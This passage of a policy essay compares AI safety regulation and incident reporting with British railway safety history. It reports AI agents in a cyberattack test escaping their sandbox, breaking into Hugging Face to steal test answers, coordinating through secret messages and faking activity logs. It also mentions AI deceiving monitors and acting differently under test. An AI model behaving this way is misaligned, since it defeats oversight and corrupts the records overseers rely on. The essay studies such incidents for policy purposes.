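The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not say which safeguards they must use. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office started enforcing the Act a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

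The clearest measure to date in the third case is the safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish their own.

| | Safeguards against sexual images | Crisis referral by chatbots | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
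| First working use | 2022 or earlier | 2022 or earlier | 2023 |
| First official recommendation, at the latest | March 2026 | 2025 | May 2024 |
| Mandate | July 2026 (EU) | May 2025 (New York) | September 2025 (California) |
| Duty applies from | December 2026 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| General use | not yet | uncertain | uncertain |
| Years, first use to mandate | 4 or more | 2 or more | 2 |

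The last column is the least comparable with the railway figures. Inspectors had seen the block system prevent collisions before they recommended it, but nobody has yet seen a safety framework prevent a catastrophe, so it is not a known fix in the same sense. In two years, California made it compulsory to write the precautions down and keep to them.

### What companies must report, and how fast

The modern rules on reporting differ from the British rule of 1842 mainly in what counts as an incident.

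| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1842 | Serious injury to a member of the public | 48 hours | Board of Trade | Inspector's report, by law from 1871 |
| California | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
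| New York, from 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the new office |
| EU | Serious incidents with the most capable models | Without undue delay | AI Office | No duty to publish reports |

In California the first kind of incident is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

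The EU's definition is broader in some ways, since it includes any incident that leads to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for providers' first reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms.

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the American definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message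 board and used it to leave each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

A senior official in the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how that could be true. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first three of the law's four kinds of report. The fourth would require someone to establish that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and both points were open to argument. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to supply the information needed to settle such points. The first three kinds apply only after harm has occurred, so they are little help if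 the first such harm is irreversible.

The early railway returns similarly left out some of the workers who were killed. AI companies also use their most capable models internally, often before the public can use them.

Some critics think SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have closed the gap. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is hard to verify because the bill was never tested in practice. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

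### Who can investigate

No American AI office investigates incidents and publishes its findings as the Inspectorate did. A Californian incident report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies, and the public has no right to see it. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have investigative powers, because officials often do not know which details they need until after a serious event.

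After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The company limited them to the eighteen days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Like the railway inquiries before 1871, this one depended on the company's consent. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation.

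The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. These powers exceed those the Inspectorate had for most of the nineteenth century. But the AI Act binds officials to confidentiality and does not require them to publish an account of each serious incident. After 1871, a railway company's rivals, passengers and opponents in court could read what the inspector thought had gone wrong. An AI developer that wants to learn from other companies' incidents may have to rely on what those companies choose to disclose.

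### A delay that no incident prompted

Companies can also act before an incident happens or a law is passed. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its work on alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend), and was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects.

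Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the six-week delay (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The Great Western also fitted its warning device before any law required it, but the device saved the wages of fogsignalmen. Anthropic's training delay gave its competitors time, so other companies have less commercial reason to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development.

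No law required the delay. Under SB 53, a higher standard binds Anthropic only if the company writes it into its published framework. The company can later change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

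## Whether AI safety can rely on learning from incidents

Anthropic delayed a training run because of dangers that had not yet hurt anyone, but British railway law was rarely made that way. The requirements for new lines copied methods that the best companies had already tried, and the Acts of 1889 and 1900 and the Regulations of 1999 all followed deaths. Learning from accidents was slow, but it eventually made trains very safe. It can do the same for AI only if AI failures, like railway accidents, leave behind evidence, a remedy and a government able to act.

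### What let the railways learn

Railway accidents did limited damage. The deadliest in Britain, at Quintinshill, killed about 226 people, and trains kept running on the rest of the network. Similar accidents kept happening, so inspectors could compare them. Wilson drew on 640 investigated accidents to work out which devices would have saved the most lives.

Inspectors could usually find the cause of an accident. After the Armagh accident, Hutchinson sent the same engine up the same hill with a similar train and tested the hand brake. Often another line was already using a remedy. The technology changed slowly enough that the remedy was still useful when the law required it. Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1872 still met the conditions that Parliament set in 1889. No accident disabled the government, and six days after Armagh, Hicks Beach was answering questions in the Commons.

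The table applies these six conditions to AI. The entries are judgements, and the last two columns describe events that have not happened.

| Condition | Harms from today's AI | Mass-casualty attack using AI | Lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage is limited | Usually | No | No |
| Similar accidents recur | Yes | Possibly, at terrible cost | No |
| Investigators can find the cause | Often, if the company keeps records | Probably | Perhaps nobody could investigate |
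| A remedy already works somewhere | Partly | Partly | Not yet |
| The technology changes slowly | No | No | No |
| A government survives to act | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not |

Every death is irreversible, but "irreversible failure" here means one that does damage a society cannot repair or takes away its ability to correct the system afterwards. A biological attack might kill millions, but the government would probably survive and could pass laws the next month. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they might never be able to apply what they had learned.

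Today's AI harms are much closer to railway accidents. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died fourteen months apart after long conversations with chatbots from different companies. Their chat records survived, other services already referred users to crisis lines, and New York passed a law. Self-driving car crashes are also similar to railway accidents, because each does limited damage and there will be others to compare it with. In *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us* (2023), Parsons, Rivett and Anderson drew lessons for self-driving cars from steam-age accidents, including Clayton Tunnel, and accepted that some self-driving accidents are inevitable.

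The pace of change is a problem even for these smaller harms. According to *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), American regulators typically need six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. At that pace, a rule finished today would have been started before ChatGPT was released. Rules that require a result but leave the method open, like the brake conditions of 1889, last longer.

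Finding causes also depends on what records companies keep and disclose. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, points out that AI companies retain considerable power to define the risks and how they are scrutinised. In the Hugging Face breach, some of the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Hutchinson had to deal with witnesses who might lie, but not with equipment that could fake evidence about itself.

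### Three ways of controlling accidents

Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety for decades at Denmark's Risø laboratory, sorted accidents by how often they happen and how much damage they do. The worse an accident could be, the rarer it generally must be for a society to accept it. He described three strategies that had developed in response.

| Strategy | Kind of accident | How people learn what is safe | Examples |
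|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Frequent and small | Counting injuries over time | Accidents at work |
| Evolutionary | Infrequent, medium-sized | Redesigning after the latest major accident | Train collisions, air crashes, hotel fires |
| Analytical | Very rare and unacceptable | Predicting how an accident could happen and building independent defences | Nuclear power plants |

British railway law used the first two. The Act of 1900 rested on yearly counts of dead workers, and the Act of 1889 followed Armagh. Nuclear engineers cannot work like this, because they would have to wait for a meltdown to learn how to prevent one. What they can do is test each defence separately. If a plant has three independent defences and each fails once in 100 times, the chance that all three fail together is

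0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

The calculation holds only if the defences are independent. If a single cause defeats all three one time in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, however good each defence is. At Armagh the single cause was largely Elliott, who had the train divided, which released the vacuum brakes, and called the guard away from the hand brake.

A lasting loss of control of an AI system belongs in the same class as a nuclear meltdown in its consequences, but people understand the danger much less well. Reactor designers know the physics of what they are trying to contain, while nobody can yet list the ways a very capable AI system might escape control. A system that could deceive its monitors might also be a common cause of failure in several defences at once. Rasmussen thought predictive analysis worked for tightly structured systems such as power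 plants, but he wrote that finding the boundaries of safe operation for loosely structured systems was still a research problem.

Some researchers are trying to adapt the analytical strategy anyway. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies system-theoretic process analysis, a method of working out in advance how the people, organisations and machines that control a dangerous process could fail to control it. The analysis produces written scenarios, which companies could share with governments. Officials could then plan and rehearse before any accident, though only for scenarios that someone had thought of.

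Rasmussen also explained that when a system has several defences, a company can neglect one without any visible effect, so pressure to cut costs gradually weakens them all. At Hexthorpe, the railway had suspended the block system during race week for years before the collision. An AI developer that relaxed one safeguard to keep up with a competitor might likewise see nothing go wrong for a long time.

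### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to prevent every accident in advance would make people less safe. He set out an early version of the argument in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Wildavsky said that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, and that a rule of "no trials without guarantees against error" would stop all new activities. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

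He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, the capacity to recover from unexpected harm. Possible harms are endless, so guarding against all of them uses up money and skill that a society will need when something unforeseen goes wrong. The cost also drives out small firms. The large organisations that remain all respond in the same way, so if one is wrong, they all are. He preferred to spread the risks across many technologies.

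Railways offer some support for relying on trial and error. Nobody could have written the 1877 brake conditions in 1830, because engineers worked out what a good brake must do by running trains with bad ones. But Parliament imposed advance requirements on new lines from 1842, and companies still opened 426 miles in 1858 alone. Those requirements, such as proper signals, fell far short of a guarantee against all error. The British delays also came after the learning, since trial and error had shown by the 1850s that the block system worked, yet people went on dying in preventable collisions for another three decades.

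Wildavsky accepted some anticipation, and in the 1979 letter he was willing to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already considered a world in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, and wrote that there "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". In *Searching for Safety* (1988), his fuller statement of the theory, Wildavsky still held that resilience is usually the better strategy, but agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His theory therefore leaves room for advance requirements on AI if one accepts that an irreversible failure is a real possibility. Much of the disagreement is about whether it is, rather than about Wildavsky's theory.

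### Decisions that nobody can undo

Wildavsky also objected to caution itself. A proper risk assessment already weighs how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so being conservative on top of that, he argued, counts the same fear twice.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to develop wild land. If a choice is irreversible, its benefits are uncertain, and people expect to learn more later, then keeping the choice open has value, even for people who are not afraid. Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the resulting tendency to hold back.

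The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example with invented numbers. A government can irreversibly clear a forest for farming, but it does not yet know whether the forest is valuable. Suppose the forest is equally likely to be valuable or not. If the government never clears it, the total benefit is 320 if the forest is valuable and 60 if not. If the government waits and clears it later, the benefit is 140 either way.

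- Preserving the forest for ever is worth (320 + 60) / 2 = 190 on average.
- Waiting, finding out, and then choosing is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230.

Clearing the forest now is right only if it is worth more than 230, whereas a simple comparison with permanent preservation would require only 190. The extra 40 comes entirely from being able to use later knowledge, and it would apply even to a government that did not mind risk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) also separate the effect from risk aversion in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Other economists had found cases where the effect does not hold, but Narain and colleagues argue that the real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice.

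For AI, the irreversible step might be publishing a model's weights, which the developer cannot recall, or running a system that could resist correction. The argument then favours holding back, but waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If they can learn about advanced AI only by building and using it, a pause gains little, and Wildavsky's point applies again. Small, contained trials partly solve this problem.

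Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's discussion of global warming, money spent on prevention cannot be recovered, but damage that builds up during a delay cannot be undone either. A pause in AI might likewise delay medicines that would have saved lives. The value of waiting may also be small. In a study of forests in Costa Rica that the OECD describes, it mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

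### What a delay costs when the failure is irreversible

**Illustration.** Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an irreversible failure, and a known rule would remove that risk completely. The chance that the failure happens during a delay of n years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Twelve years separated the Board's brake circular from the Act of 1889, and the block system took about forty from first use to mandate.

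| Yearly chance of failure | Chance during a 12-year delay | Chance during a 40-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| **1%** | **11%** | **33%** |
| 5% | 46% | 87% |

The 1 per cent is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody knows the true figure, and the result depends heavily on it, as the other rows show. If the rule removed only half the risk, delaying it by twelve years would add about 5.5 percentage points to the risk instead of 11.

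The same delay does much less harm when accidents are of ordinary size. A 1 per cent yearly chance of another Armagh means an average of 0.8 deaths a year, and the government can end the delay if the accident happens. If a failure is irreversible, a government that waits for it before acting will act too late, so it can learn from incidents only if smaller ones come first.

### Whether smaller incidents will come first

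People who work on AI risk call such an incident a warning shot, meaning a limited disaster or near miss that prompts governments to prevent a much larger one. Some expect one to come early enough because AI systems are often very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system might attempt something harmful and fail publicly before a more capable one succeeds.

The Hugging Face breach looks like an example of an incident that led to action. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law afterwards. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that by late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. Companies were responding, but Parekh thought governments were mostly still debating and drafting.

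The doubters make two arguments. The first is that the warning may concern the wrong danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that a system able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down, so any visible disaster would come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, governments might crack down on that kind of misuse and let the race for more powerful systems continue. This argument is strongest if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. If they arrive gradually, systems might for a time be capable enough to try to escape control but not to succeed.

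The other argument is that companies and countries may understand the warning and race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it. Let D be the cost of the disaster, and let π be the chance that a given developer's system turns out safe. In simplified form, the advantage of getting there first is

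prize + (π_self − π_rival) × D

If both systems are equally safe, the second term is zero, and a warning that makes D look larger changes nothing. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D gives both more reason to hurry. In this model, a warning slows the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. The model leaves out public anger and the possibility that developers will lose confidence in their own systems, but it shows why fear alone might not slow the race.

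Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to warning shots as a strategy. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), she writes that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone" and criticises allies who expect a disaster to win the argument for them. Railway history supports her view, since the Armagh accident led to an Act only with a campaign and a set of brake conditions already in place, and the deadlier Quintinshill accident led to no Act.

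A warning can also go unnoticed. In the spring of 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the error "almost started a war" (Ruberry 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). The public heard about the incident only in September.

### The danger of acting too soon

An early rule can require the wrong thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is an evidence review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It weighs the same two risks as the defenders of SB 53, that acting early may entrench a useless measure and that waiting may leave people exposed, and calls the choice an "evidence dilemma".

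The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for patience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and prefer policies that make society more resilient whatever happens. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. This is close to Wildavsky's argument for spreading risks.

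Incidents do not always correct such mistakes. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argues that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is more that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes than that AI went rogue. The Clayton Tunnel collision had a similar effect when opponents of the telegraph used it to argue against the technology.

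A different criticism is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the systems people use now. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and want developers to study how whole organisations fail. They draw on disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and find that people usually knew the hazards beforehand but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Some people at NASA and its contractors, for example, knew about the weakness in Challenger's seals. The finding is the strongest reason to work on present systems, since the habits that let companies ignore small dangers would also let them ignore large ones. It is also a reason to doubt that a warning will be enough.

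Early rules can be dangerous. On the railways, for example, a law based on the 1858 brake circular would have spread brakes that failed when a train divided. But Parliament could have amended that law. If a mistaken rule can be reversed but the accident it is meant to prevent cannot, the irreversibility effect favours making the rule, as long as lawmakers make it easy to revise.

### Whether a known fix exists

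The railway inspectors' recommendations were influential because the remedy already worked on another line. There is no equivalent remedy for lasting loss of control over AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of systems with much more dangerous abilities than those of the time. It would still be hard to name a method that has kept such a system under control in regular service and that an independent investigator has endorsed.

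Developers have more defenses against deliberate attacks. They can protect model weights from theft, filter dangerous requests, and draw on long experience with ordinary computer security. But these measures give only partial protection, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

The railways also had a crude remedy that needed no new technology. In 1858 the Comber company promised never to run more than one engine on its line at a time. This reliably prevented collisions between trains but reduced the traffic the line could carry. The AI equivalent is to limit how capable a system developers may build or run until they can show that it is safe. Such a limit would protect people even if no one understood the systems it prevented. But it would mean giving up much more than the Comber company did, and one company's promise does not bind its rivals. The Comber company might have broken its promise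 if it had been competing with another line for all the traffic in Ireland.

### Where the railway comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that such comparisons can supply useful concepts, show what is unlikely to work and widen the range of policies people consider, although critics often dismiss them because the technologies differ. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

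The railway comparison also needs care. The Board of Trade could inspect a railway line because it was fixed in place and belonged to a company under British law, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and run them in another country. Railway signals were mainly meant to prevent accidents, but AI safeguards must also withstand attackers who study them in order to defeat them. An AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Finally, Britain benefited from making its railways safe even if French railways were dangerous. A country would benefit much less from making only its own AI systems safe, because the worst AI failures could cross borders.

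AI also has more uses than trains. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) looks at British regulators of medicines, food, aviation, rail and nuclear energy and concludes that AI has no perfect analogue. It argues that many risks depend on how people use a system rather than on what the underlying model can do. Nobody can check every use of a chatbot the way an inspector could check every use of a railway line in a day.

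The railway comparison works better for how companies and governments behave when they know about a danger and fixing it costs money. Directors who waited for a standard, ministers who preferred publicity to compulsion and investigators without legal powers all have close counterparts today. The history is useful evidence of how long people put off known remedies, but it provides almost no evidence about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

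### Precautions that do not wait for a disaster

Governments have five main ways to act before an irreversible failure, and the railways tried some version of each.

**Approval before release** has the best record. It brought interlocking to new lines about thirty years before old lines had to have it. But an inspector can enforce only the standards he has. Hutchinson passed the Tay Bridge because Britain had no rule on wind pressure. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing persuaded regulators that a new control system on its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. Approval of AI models would also have to start before public release, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an internal test.

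Published investigations of near misses are the closest substitute for learning from accidents, because without them other developers cannot tell whether they have the same weakness. Some organisations already publish them voluntarily. The reference list of *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes Anthropic's investigation of three incidents in its cybersecurity tests and a security incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, both published within three weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to European financial rules that require firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause, so that many small incidents can together trigger a response.

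But information alone did little to make the railways safer. Wynne's report on the frozen signal at Hatfield did not prevent the collision at Abbots Ripton, and thirty earlier cases of forgetful signalmen did not prevent the one at Quintinshill. Somebody with authority has to read the reports and require a change.

**Safety cases** reverse the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues use the term for a reasoned case, backed by test results and other evidence, that one particular system is safe enough for one particular use. The developer writes it, an independent reviewer tests it, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Their sketch of a safety case for AI sets a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No company could show this from experience. To be 95 per cent confident, it would need about

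3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million

years of operation without such an event. The case has to rest on reasoning, for example that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. That particular argument weakens as models improve.

Critics quoted by Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases give false assurance. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little hard evidence of how well they work. A safety case could leave out the worst accidents because nobody could quantify them, as British Rail's 1994 analysis of train protection did. A company that writes its own safety case is tempted to make the same omission, so the reviewer needs the expertise to notice it and the power to reject the case.

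**Standing powers** let a regulator act without a new law, which is how the wind standard for bridges and the 1999 Regulations came so quickly. But the brake-lever rule and the minister's refusal in 1952 to order train control show that a power may go unused for years. New York's new AI office will have power to make rules, which could also go unused. Writing "shall" instead of "may", as Maddison suggested in 1900, would help, especially with a deadline.

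**Triggers agreed beforehand** deal with the moment when officials are most likely to hesitate. Some AI companies have made if-then commitments to add certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments should likewise settle who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before anyone crosses a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control proposes five levels of severity so that policymakers know when to step in.

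The government acted on railway brakes faster when it had named a specific condition for acting. The Board of Trade's 1877 circular threatened the companies with interference but set no date, and the law did not require the brakes for another twelve years. After the Armagh accident in 1889, Hicks Beach said he would consider a bill if Hutchinson reached one particular finding about the brakes, and he introduced one a week after Hutchinson signed the report.

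If a failure would be irreversible, the trigger for requiring safety measures has to come before the harm, so it must depend on something measurable, such as what a model can do in tests or how often agents evade their controls. It also matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. California's officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold, though OpenAI knew the relevant facts much better than they did.
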